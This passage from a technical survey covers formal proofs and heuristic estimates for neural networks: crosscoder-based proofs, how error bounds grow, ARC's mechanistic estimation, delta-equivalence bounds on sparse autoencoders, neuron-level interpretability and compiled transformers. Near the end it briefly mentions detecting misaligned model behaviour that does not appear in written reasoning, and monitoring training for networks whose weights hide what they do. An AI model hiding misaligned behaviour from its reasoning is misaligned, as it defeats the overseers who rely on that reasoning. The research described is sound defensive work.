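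More recent work aims at larger models. The most direct continuation is *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, which proposes to derive the proof from a crosscoder instead of writing it by hand. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's internal numbers, from all layers at once, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features. Gross described to Filan how such a proof would work:

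1. List the active features for every example in a dataset, and compute what the model's accuracy would be if the crosscoder were perfect. This skips almost all of the model's layers.
2. Bound how far the crosscoder's version of each example is from the real one.
3. Bound how much that error could grow on its way through the model.

Doing the third step separately for each example would save no computation. The proof instead runs pairs of features through the model and bounds how much each pair interacts. This takes about n² runs for n features, so it saves computation only if the dataset has many more than n² examples. The theorem would also cover only a fixed dataset, not every possible input. If some pairs interact strongly, the bound gets worse, but the proof then shows which features need more study.

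Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite a forthcoming 2025 paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations, but give no results from it.

Two related projects prove a different kind of claim. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for circuits that an automated search finds inside a network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses automatic solvers to check claims about circuits, such as that a circuit gives the same answers as the model on a stated set of inputs. Its tasks, which include closing a quotation with the right kind of mark and choosing the right type of bracket, are closer to real text than modular addition is.

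Somani's larger experiment uses a model on the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which makes it much larger than the other networks in this section. But Somani changed the model considerably to make it checkable, replacing softmax with sparsemax, which is made of linear pieces, and replacing the attention heads that the circuit keeps with short programs. The solver's result applies to this altered model, not the original. The quotation circuit needed only three connections, but an exact match for brackets required all 144 attention heads, so that explanation didn't compress the model.

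### How much depended on exact algebra

The group proof works mostly because of symmetry. The task has the same structure at every input, so the ideal network has the same lead on all 14,400. Nobody knows of a similar symmetry in ordinary language.

Wu and colleagues also knew which structures to look for, because mathematicians have a complete list of the basic matrix representations of S₅. Standard software generates these representations, so a program could compare each neuron with every candidate. The addition proof similarly relies on an integral that has an exact formula. Even so, Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive.

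Exact algebra in the task did not guarantee that the method would work. When Wu and colleagues tried two smaller groups, the share of networks that did not fit the explanation rose from 45% for S₅ to 48% for rearrangements of four objects and 78% for A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements. Missing pairs of corners were more common when a group's shapes were large relative to the group. For example, one shape in the A₅ networks is an icosahedron, whose 12 corners make 144 pairs. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the networks' loss, which measures confidence as well as correctness, but got no meaningful result even for S₅.

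Some of the techniques may still carry over. Yip and colleagues think one could order the neurons of other MLP layers and treat them as samples from a smooth curve, even where the curve has no exact formula. The group proof bounds an ideal model and then its distance from the real one. This approach doesn't depend on algebra, and the crosscoder proof uses it too. But it needs an efficient way to work out what the ideal model does on all inputs. For S₅, symmetry reduced that work to a single run, while a crosscoder with 10,000 features would require checking about 50 million pairs of features.

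## Why do the proofs weaken as networks grow?

A compact proof compares a network with a simpler description of it and bounds the difference. In the networks studied so far, the difference is usually small but the bound is much larger. Unless someone can show that the many small errors partly cancel, the bound has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up, and a bigger network has more of them.

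### A max network with slightly wrong weights

The hand-designed network x + ReLU(y − x) computes the larger of two numbers exactly. Training would only get close to these weights. Suppose it produced

    g(x, y) = 1.01x + 0.98 · ReLU(0.99y − 1.02x) + 0.01

How far can g(x, y) be from max(x, y) when both inputs lie between 0 and 1? The cheapest proof takes the errors one at a time and assumes the worst about each:

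    1.01x instead of x                        at most 0.01
    0.01 added at the end                     at most 0.01
    0.99y − 1.02x instead of y − x            at most 0.98 × (0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 0.03
    0.98 instead of 1 in front of the ReLU    at most 0.02
    ─────────────────────────────────────
    total                                     about 0.07

(The third line uses the fact that a ReLU never enlarges a difference.) Splitting into cases gives the exact answer:

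- If y ≤ x, the ReLU is off and the error is 0.01x + 0.01, which is between 0.01 and 0.02.
- If the ReLU is on, the error is 0.0104x − 0.0298y + 0.01, which is between −0.02 and 0.01.
- In the thin strip where y is slightly larger than x but the ReLU is still off, the error is between −0.01 and 0.02.

So the true worst error is 0.02, and the bound of 0.07 is more than three times too high. The four worst cases can't happen together, since the error in 1.01x is largest at x = 1 and the error in 0.98 is largest at x = 0. Also, the first two errors raise the output and the other two lower it. Accounting for this reduces the bound to 0.05 without splitting into cases.

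### Several layers

To find the largest of four numbers, one can run a knockout tournament, max(max(a, b), max(c, d)), with a copy of g for each match. The second round then receives inputs that are already slightly wrong. Suppose each input is off by up to e. Taking the errors separately again, the bare x contributes up to 1.01e and the ReLU contributes up to 0.98 × (0.99 + 1.02)e, or 1.97e. Together with the new errors, this gives

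    bound after the next round  =  2.98e + 0.07

In fact the error barely grows. When the ReLU is off, only the bare x counts, and it contributes at most 1.01e. When the ReLU is on, the two effects of x almost cancel (1.01 − 0.98 × 1.02 is about 0.01), which leaves less than e in total. The true rule is therefore 1.01e + 0.02:

| Rounds | Numbers compared | True worst error | Bound from separate worst cases |
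|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.08 | 2.7 |

After three rounds, the bound on the network's error is already above 0.5, the largest error possible for a network that always answers 0.5.

A person can repair the proof in this example. The weights on x nearly cancel because the designer included x twice with opposite signs, which is why the network computes a maximum. A lemma stating this gives the rule 1.01e + 0.02, and the bound becomes exact. Structureless error remains when nobody can supply such a lemma.

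### Errors that look like noise

In the worst case, 10,000 errors of size 0.001, each either positive or negative, add up to 10. If the signs are as mixed as coin flips, the total is typically about 0.1. Adding up the errors would give the actual total, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid this work, and the errors may combine differently for every input. For n errors, the worst-case total is about √n times the typical one, so wide networks have this problem as well as deep ones.

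Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a single attention head. In their transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. They removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving four remainders that look like noise. Attention depends on the differences between scores in the same row. In the model they studied most closely, the product of the remainders can change these differences by at most 1.85, which is harmless because the score rises by about 7 on the same scale each time the number increases by one.

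The figure of 1.85 comes from multiplying out all four remainders. These are the cheaper methods they tried:

| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out three of the matrices and bound the effect of the fourth | 5.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can lengthen any vector | 43 |
| Use the largest differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

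The 43 comes from factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Each is the most its matrix can do to a vector chosen to suit it, but a vector that suits one matrix will generally not come out pointing in the direction that suits the next. (The product is about 30, and comparing two entries adds a factor of √2.)

The proved accuracy of this model was 64% with the bound of 5.7 and 29% with the bound of 97. The bound of 2,732 gives no useful guarantee of accuracy. It corresponds to about 390 steps, and the numbers only go up to 63, so the proof could not rule out that the model attends mostly to the smallest number. The real remainder corresponds to about a quarter of a step.

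### Is there always a reason why errors cancel?

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up across a network's layers. As evidence, they cite Hänni and colleagues (2024), who found that networks can correct small errors even when their weights are random. Neither design nor training shaped those weights, so they contain no mechanism for an interpretability researcher to find.

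A short argument shows that errors cancel for nearly all random choices of weights. But it doesn't show that a particular network isn't one of the exceptions, and training doesn't choose weights at random. To prove the claim for one network, someone still has to check its weights, and the table above shows how much a check that uses little compute can lose.

The only evidence for the conjecture is an analogy with random networks and one attention head for which several people failed to find a better argument. Someone might still find a lemma, as happened with the tournament. But if the conjecture is right, better interpretability tools won't be enough, because no short explanation exists for them to find.

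### Estimates in place of bounds

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might give up worst-case bounds and settle for heuristic guarantees about the typical case. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also funded their study. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians and physicists already use informally:

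    if nothing is known about how X and Y are related, estimate
    average of (X · Y)  =  (average of X) · (average of Y)

The figure of 0.1 for the sum of the 10,000 errors depends on this rule. Squaring the sum gives 10,000 squares, which add up to 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01, and about 100 million products of two different errors. If each error is positive as often as negative, each of these products averages zero under the rule, so the typical size of the sum is √0.01 = 0.1. A proof that used only the sizes of the errors could not establish a bound below 10.

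The rule can also answer questions that seem out of reach for proof. One example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, makes every output bit zero. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%, so the estimate is 63% that such an input exists. A proof would have to settle whether one exists, and trying all the inputs is impossible.

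An estimate of this kind is open to revision. For example, a number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime were unrelated to whether x + 2 is prime, there would be about 6,200 pairs of primes x and x + 2 below one million. But the two are related, because if x is odd then so is x + 2. Correcting for this and for similar effects with other divisors raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the true count is 8,169. Without any correction, the estimate for pairs x and x + 1 would also be about 6,200. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

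Something similar can happen inside a network. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small logic circuit whose last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier values is 1. Each of these values is 1 with probability 3/8. If they were independent, the output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 47%. The right answer is 25%, because the two values share an input and so tend to agree. (From the two probabilities alone, one can prove only that the answer is between 0% and 75%.)

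Christiano and colleagues want a program that evaluates heuristic arguments, as a proof checker evaluates proofs. A proof checker either accepts a proof or gives no verdict on the claim. Their "heuristic estimator" would always give a number, and it would consider a whole set of arguments because a later one can overturn an earlier one. They list six properties it should have, such as respecting any valid proof and ignoring irrelevant arguments. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six, and their best attempt for circuits often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

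### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC gave this research a measurable target. ARC's *Competing with sampling* compares estimates with sampling, which means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. According to its "matching sampling principle", every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the list of its weights, that would let an estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

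The estimator must be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but roughly it means never assuming that unexamined inputs resemble the examined ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, and the only available argument gives an average of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would use the observed 1s for those 100 inputs and keep its estimate of 0 for all the others until someone supplied a reason why the network outputs 1.

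This helps with estimating the probability of rare events. ARC's example is a failure that needs three independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately, using about three million samples in total. ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to appear in any test.

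ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. In compact proofs, by contrast, the main ideas came from a person's understanding of the model.

The first results were about problems simpler than networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several kinds of random problem, such as estimating how much of a space satisfies a list of random linear inequalities. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) contains the main result on networks, a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any input.

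The calculation is simple for one neuron. Suppose it receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. A textbook formula gives the average output of the ReLU as 5/√(2π), or about 2.

After the first layer, the numbers no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the algorithm also tracks cumulants, which are statistics that describe the numbers' spread, their correlations and their departures from a bell curve. It computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some order K, and mostly treats higher ones as zero. This is the presumption of independence again. It is nearly right for different neurons in a wide random network, but it fails for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, because a neuron is not independent of itself. When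 Wu and colleagues left out their corrections for those terms, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

With the corrections, the method does better on wider networks, even though extra width loosens a worst-case bound. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth, a width of n and a small enough target error, their best algorithm is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, while most of the experiments use ReLUs. The method's advantage over sampling shrank with depth. When both methods used the same computation on networks with 256 neurons per layer, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

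Wu and colleagues also tested their algorithm on rare events, estimating how often an output neuron's input exceeds a threshold. The algorithm used as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which would give almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. Its typical error was under 30% even for events 100 times rarer than that.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, which ARC attributes to unoptimised code.

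### From random networks to trained ones

None of these guarantees covers a trained network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The missing inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the estimator would need extra input specifying which ones to track.

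Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. ARC has also made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Full explanations are scarce even for tiny models, and ARC's *AlgZoo* offers trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights as unsolved test cases. A public contest that ARC launched in 2026, with at least $100,000 in prizes, is still about random networks.

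Paul Christiano, who rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that network behaviour always has a good explanation. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time.

### What an estimate gives up

How much is lost by replacing a proof with an estimate depends on the claim. For a kernel like seL4, a single exception can be a security hole, so an estimate that exceptions are rare would be a poor substitute for the theorem. Gross and colleagues were bounding an average accuracy, and for an average, a good estimate may be more useful than a valid lower bound of 0%.

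Even for averages, an estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. The theorem about random MLPs bounds the average error over all random weights, not the error for any one network. The argument about x and x + 1 would give a probability of 1 that infinitely many such pairs are both prime, although 2 and 3 are the only pair. One of ARC's researchers concedes that these estimators can perform terribly when their assumptions are false. ARC replies that such failures are never coincidences, so each has a reason that someone could add to the explanation. That may be true, but someone would have to find the reason before relying on the estimate.

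A checked proof is safe to accept from anyone, but even a valid argument can make an estimate worse, so it matters who supplies the arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate less accurate. Someone who chose which true facts to reveal could usually skew the estimate on purpose.

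ARC proposes to draw the explanation from training itself, using a separate program that would monitor the whole process and record structure as it enters the weights. ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to verify the explanation, because some true facts about a network may have no short proof. For example, training might try many random sets of weights and keep one whose average output is, by chance, far higher than its structure would suggest. The program could report this but not prove it briefly. Monitoring training might also be the only way to handle a network whose weights hide what it does. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than running it would. ARC aims for the monitoring program to take no longer than training, which would roughly double the computation needed to produce a model.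 Nobody could apply the method to a finished model without having observed its training.

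## Are interpretations of language models accurate enough to build proofs on?

The compact proofs described so far began with explanations of small networks that pick a maximum, add numbers or combine rearrangements. Most published explanations of language models instead describe a second network trained to imitate part of the model, so a proof built on one also has to bound the difference between the two networks. The first bounds of this kind for language models appeared in September 2026, and in most layers they are far too loose to support a proof about a model's output.

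### Features and stand-ins

Interpretability researchers describe a language model in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that a person can name, such as one that represents a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. A circuit is a group of features or model parts that together produce some behaviour.

The neurons in MLP layers seemed to make poor features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a replacement network with many more hidden units, only a few of which are active on any input. There are two main kinds:

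    sparse autoencoder:   SAE(h)  =  D · φ(E · h + b) + c   ≈   h
    transcoder:           TC(h)   =  D · φ(E · h + b) + c   ≈   MLP(h)

Here h is the model's list of numbers for one token, φ is ReLU or a similar function, and each network has its own weights D, E, b and c. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reproduce h, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce what an MLP layer computes from h. For GPT-2, where h has 768 numbers, commonly used SAEs and transcoders have 24,576 features per layer. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

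*Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces every MLP layer of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder and graphs how the transcoder features affect one another on a given prompt. To make the replacement match the model exactly on that prompt, the method fixes the attention at the values it has there and adds an error term to correct the transcoder's mistakes. But each prompt needs its own attention values and error terms, and finding them requires running the original model. A proof that did this for every input would be no shorter than brute force.

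Fixing the attention also leaves out part of the mechanism. Knowledge Atlas, a set of notes on the method, says that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to one position and not another, and that they give satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts. For the small transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, a graph like this would show the model copying the 40 but not why it attended to the 40. Gross and colleagues needed to know why to prove anything about the model's accuracy.

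### Accuracy on test prompts

Replacement networks can closely match the original model on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that for a model with 0.6 billion weights, the replacement predicted the same next token as the model 98.7% of the time. That figure comes from test prompts and doesn't limit how much the two could differ on other inputs.

A convincing explanation can also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Two SAEs trained on the same model and data may learn different features.

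A proof would need facts about features that hold for every input. One can compute from a transcoder's weights, without reference to any particular input, how strongly one feature tends to drive another. But according to *Circuit Insights* (2025), parts of the model that depend on context interfere with these connections. A common correction uses statistics on which features are active together, so the corrected connections depend on the dataset that supplied the statistics and are no longer facts about all inputs.

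### Delta-equivalence

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace test prompts with a bound over a whole set of inputs. Let H be a set of possible values of h at some layer. A replacement network is δ-equivalent to the model on H if

    for every h in H, every coordinate of the error is between −δ and δ

    error  =  h − SAE(h)           for a sparse autoencoder
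    error  =  MLP(h) − TC(h)       for a transcoder

To choose H, they take a sentence from Wikipedia and generate rewordings of it. They run every version through the model and record h at one chosen word. H is the smallest box that contains every recorded value, so it also contains infinitely many values that none of these sentences produced.

Ladner and Althoff treat the layer and its stand-in as a single network that outputs their difference, and give it to an automatic verifier that computes linear bounds. A one-number example shows why the subtraction has to come first. Suppose h is between 1 and 3, the layer computes 2h, and the stand-in computes 1.9h + 0.1:

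    bounded separately:   2h is between 2 and 6
                          1.9h + 0.1 is between 2 and 5.8
                          so the difference is between −3.8 and 4

    subtracted first:     2h − (1.9h + 0.1)  =  0.1h − 0.1
                          so the difference is between 0 and 0.2

This works only for the linear part. The verifier also has to allow some slack for each ReLU that could be on or off, as in the triangle method. This slack doesn't cancel, and there can be thousands of such ReLUs. In one SAE for GPT-2's layer 6, an average of 74 features were active on the original sentence, but about 8,400 were active somewhere in the box.

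The verifier tries different values of δ to find the smallest one it can prove, and a separate search looks for the worst error in the box. The true worst error is between the two results. The median check takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, partly because Ladner and Althoff merge the stand-in's matrices so that the verifier never handles a shape with 24,576 dimensions. Lean has checked the steps they added to the verifier, but the result still depends on the verifier itself, a MATLAB toolbox called CORA.

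### Results for GPT-2

In layer 1 of GPT-2, the SAE typically has a proved error below 1 in every coordinate, and rewording a sentence can change the model's own numbers by about as much. The errors grow in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff judge that they become too large for meaningful interpretation. The worst errors that the search found also grow, so the verifier's imprecision isn't the only cause. Transcoders generally do worse than SAEs, presumably because imitating an MLP layer is harder than copying an input.

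Other models show the same trend with depth. For an SAE on layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the worst error for the median sentence is between 0.055 and 0.225 under the smallest rewordings, which is quite close. The bounds are looser for stand-ins whose features jump from zero when they switch on, or that keep only the 32 strongest features, because a small change in h can then change the output abruptly.

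Ladner and Althoff also retrained the GPT-2 SAE for layer 6 with a new objective that penalises the size of the set of possible errors over a box, as well as the error on the original sentence. Retraining reduced the proved bound by about 90%. The retrained SAE also used about 14 features per sentence instead of 74.

The remaining bound is still large. Its median is about 50, which implies that it was about 500 before retraining, and for a quarter of the sentences it is above 870. By comparison, in the median box no coordinate of h varies by more than 0.69 in either direction. A second experiment, with boxes of the same width in every coordinate, shows how quickly the bound grows:

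| Each coordinate of h varies by up to | Median bound, original SAE | Median bound, retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining improves the bound for every box except the smallest, where it makes the bound almost three times worse. Retraining seems to have made the SAE somewhat less accurate on the original sentence but more stable around it.

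### Which features stay on top

People who use an SAE usually look at its most active features, not its reconstruction. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning can change which features are most active. Ladner and Althoff observed this in all five model families they tested.

They can also prove that some features stay. Each feature's input is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so its exact range over a box is easy to compute. Suppose a tool shows the top two of four features, with these ranges:

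    A:  8 to 10        B:  5 to 9        C:  3 to 6        D:  0 to 2

Feature A always stays in the top two because only B can reach 8, but B might drop out because A and C can both rise above 5.

In the same test on the layer 6 SAE, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features are certain to stay in the top 20, even after retraining. The true number may be higher, because the test allows all competing features to reach their maximum at once, which may be impossible. The instability may also come from GPT-2 itself, which predicts a different next token for 21% of the smallest rewordings. An SAE that represents GPT-2 faithfully should then show different features too.

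Neither result proves anything about the features' labels. A proof that a feature stays active is about a weighted sum of 768 numbers, and no theorem connects that sum to the label someone has given the feature.

### Why the result stops at one layer

The box for layer 6 comes from running particular sentences through the first five layers. Nobody has proved that every rewording of the sentence ends up in that box. To prove this, a verifier would have to start with a set of inputs to the model and bound what each attention and MLP layer does to it. Ladner and Althoff say that such bounds often become too loose to be useful, as expected from how errors grow in worst-case proofs.

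Ladner and Althoff propose to verify one block (an attention layer and the MLP layer after it) at a time. If every output that a block can produce from its box lies inside the next block's box, the results for the separate blocks can be chained together. The boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6. Larger boxes would make the bounds much worse. In the table above, widening the box fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the retrained SAE's bound from 95 to about 18,000. They hope to close the gap by using more computation and by retraining the model itself so that its outputs vary less.

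Even a complete chain would only show that each stand-in is close to its layer when it receives the model's own numbers. To prove something about the model's answers by analysing the stand-ins, one would also need to know how their errors affect the output. Suppose that a stand-in's error at the last layer is at most δ in each of 768 coordinates, and that the output weights for two tokens differ by 0.1 in each coordinate. The error can then change one token's lead over the other by up to

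    768 × 0.1 × δ  ≈  77δ

δ would have to be below about 0.065 to guarantee that a lead of 5 survives. The 0.1 and the 5 are illustrative, and real models also rescale the numbers before this step. An error at an earlier layer could grow further before it reaches this step, so a median bound of 50 at layer 6 is too large by a factor of hundreds or more.

### Reading the neurons directly

If people could understand the model's own neurons, they wouldn't need a stand-in, and there would be no δ to bound. An MLP layer's output is exactly a sum over its neurons (plus a constant in some models):

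    MLP(h)  =  a₁(h) · v₁  +  a₂(h) · v₂  +  ...

Here aᵢ(h) is how strongly neuron i fires and vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers.

Several recent studies suggest that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and traced circuits directly on neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function. In 2023, Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI that could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

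The new estimate comes from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Of these, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on the chosen thresholds. Many apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

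*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what a neuron adds to the model's numbers instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it adds the token "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would help a proof that has to follow information from one layer to the next.

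Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. Switching off the 92.2% of those neurons with the weakest activations raised the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made the neuron fire.

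That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. The difficulty of a proof depends on the number of neurons rather than the share, so by this measure larger models are harder.

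All these results are averages over ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues keep the strongest neurons on each token, so the set they keep changes from token to token. A proof would have to cover every set that could occur and assume the worst about the neurons it left out, which the experiment just set to zero. Using their descriptions, a model also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, so the highest activation in even a very large dataset is not a safe upper bound. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations, which a dataset may not contain.

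### What a proof skeleton would need

As in the earlier compact proofs, a wrong interpretation can weaken a bound but can't produce a false theorem. An AI system could therefore safely take its main lemmas from neuron descriptions or SAE features and use a proof checker to test whether they hold. The usefulness of the bound would depend on how much of the model the interpretation covers, how well its errors are bounded, and whether the results for separate layers can be combined.

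Coverage has improved the most. If 90% of neurons have one main function, a search for lemmas has far more to start from than it did in 2023. A proof about a model's most likely next token may also not need every part of the model. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a language model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce its top-ranked next tokens. But a proof that left out the rest of the model would have to show that the omitted parts can't change which token is most likely.

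The neuron descriptions also have to be restated as precise inequalities before a lemma can use them. "Fires on do-it-yourself projects" is useful to a person, but a lemma would have to state something like "aᵢ(h) is at most 0.2 for every h in this set". Nobody has published a method for turning thousands of such descriptions into inequalities tight enough to use in a proof.

Replacement networks now have error bounds for individual layers, but only the bounds for the earliest layers look small enough to be useful. The neuron studies avoid the replacement error, but they don't prove bounds on how far a neuron's behavior can differ from its description. No one has combined either approach's results across a whole language model.

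Research priorities may also be moving away from complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work by decomposing them into parts. Over the past year it has shifted towards uses that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning. A detector can be useful even if it misses some cases and explains little of the rest of the model, so better detectors may not help much with proofs.

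## Can a network be built so that proofs about it are easier?

The seL4 team made their proof easier by restricting the kernel's design, for example by keeping interrupts switched off. Researchers have tried four ways to make proofs about networks easier. They write the weights with a compiler, train networks with few connections, translate trained networks into ordinary code, or leave the network unchanged and prove something about the system around it. Depending on the approach, the theorem is about the weights, a substitute for the network, or the network's output.

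### Weights written by a compiler

A compiler can produce a transformer's weights from a readable program, much as it produces machine code. RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has instructions modelled on a transformer's layers. Some compute a value separately at each position, as an MLP layer does. Others select positions and average their values, as attention does. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. One of their examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

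    tokens                                        x     a     c     x
    is_x  =  1 for "x", 0 for anything else       1     0     0     1
    frac  =  average of is_x up to this point     1    1/2   1/3   1/2

Tracr gives each variable its own place in the lists of numbers that all the layers share. Only one MLP layer writes to the place for is_x, and only one attention head writes to the place for frac. A proof could therefore follow the program line by line, with one lemma per layer stating what that layer adds. Ordinary transformers come with no such statements about their layers.

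Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools on networks with a known mechanism, and did not prove the compiler correct. ALTA, a later compiler described in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), turns each rule for an MLP layer into a single neuron. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) includes a correctness proof for a minimal language called Cajal. As with CompCert, the theorem lets one predict what the compiled neurons will compute from the program's behavior. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) extends the language to loops. But both versions compile to linear neurons, which have no ReLUs, so the theorems cover much simpler networks than Tracr produces.

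Compiled networks are also wasteful. The small program above needs 14 numbers per token, 12 of them just to represent the input. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress compiled networks, the less important variables ended up sharing space. A lemma about one variable then has to allow for interference from the others.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiles arithmetic circuits into language models that have already been trained. The main difficulty is that these models rescale each token's numbers before every layer, by a factor λ that can vary more than 250-fold. The circuit therefore stores a reference number r next to each value x. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio survives:

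    (λ · x) / (λ · r)  =  x / r

The layers have no division instruction, so the circuit approximates the ratio with a sum of up to 39 terms, and Sah bounds the error. For instance, to decide whether a column total of 40 carries a 4 or a 3, the circuit compares it with 39.5, and the carry is right if the error is below 0.5. For totals up to 81, the worst-case error is below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the carry is guaranteed to be right. In the 16-bit format that language models usually run in, the bound is 1.43, which is too large to guarantee a correct carry.

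The 16-bit versions still did well in practice. On 1,200 six-digit problems, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B got 99.17% right and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B got all of them. Granite also reached 100% when the circuit ran in 32 bits. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples instead gave only 42.2% and 61.7%. The circuit hardly harmed the models' other abilities in Sah's tests, but it makes the models wider, adding 1,140 numbers per token to Granite's 2,560.

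But Sah supplied this arithmetic rather than having the models learn it, and a model can get the same answers by calling a calculator, which is far easier to verify. It is still as hard as before to prove anything about the billions of trained weights around the circuit, including those that determine which sum the model writes down.

### Training with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, which they trained on Python code, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

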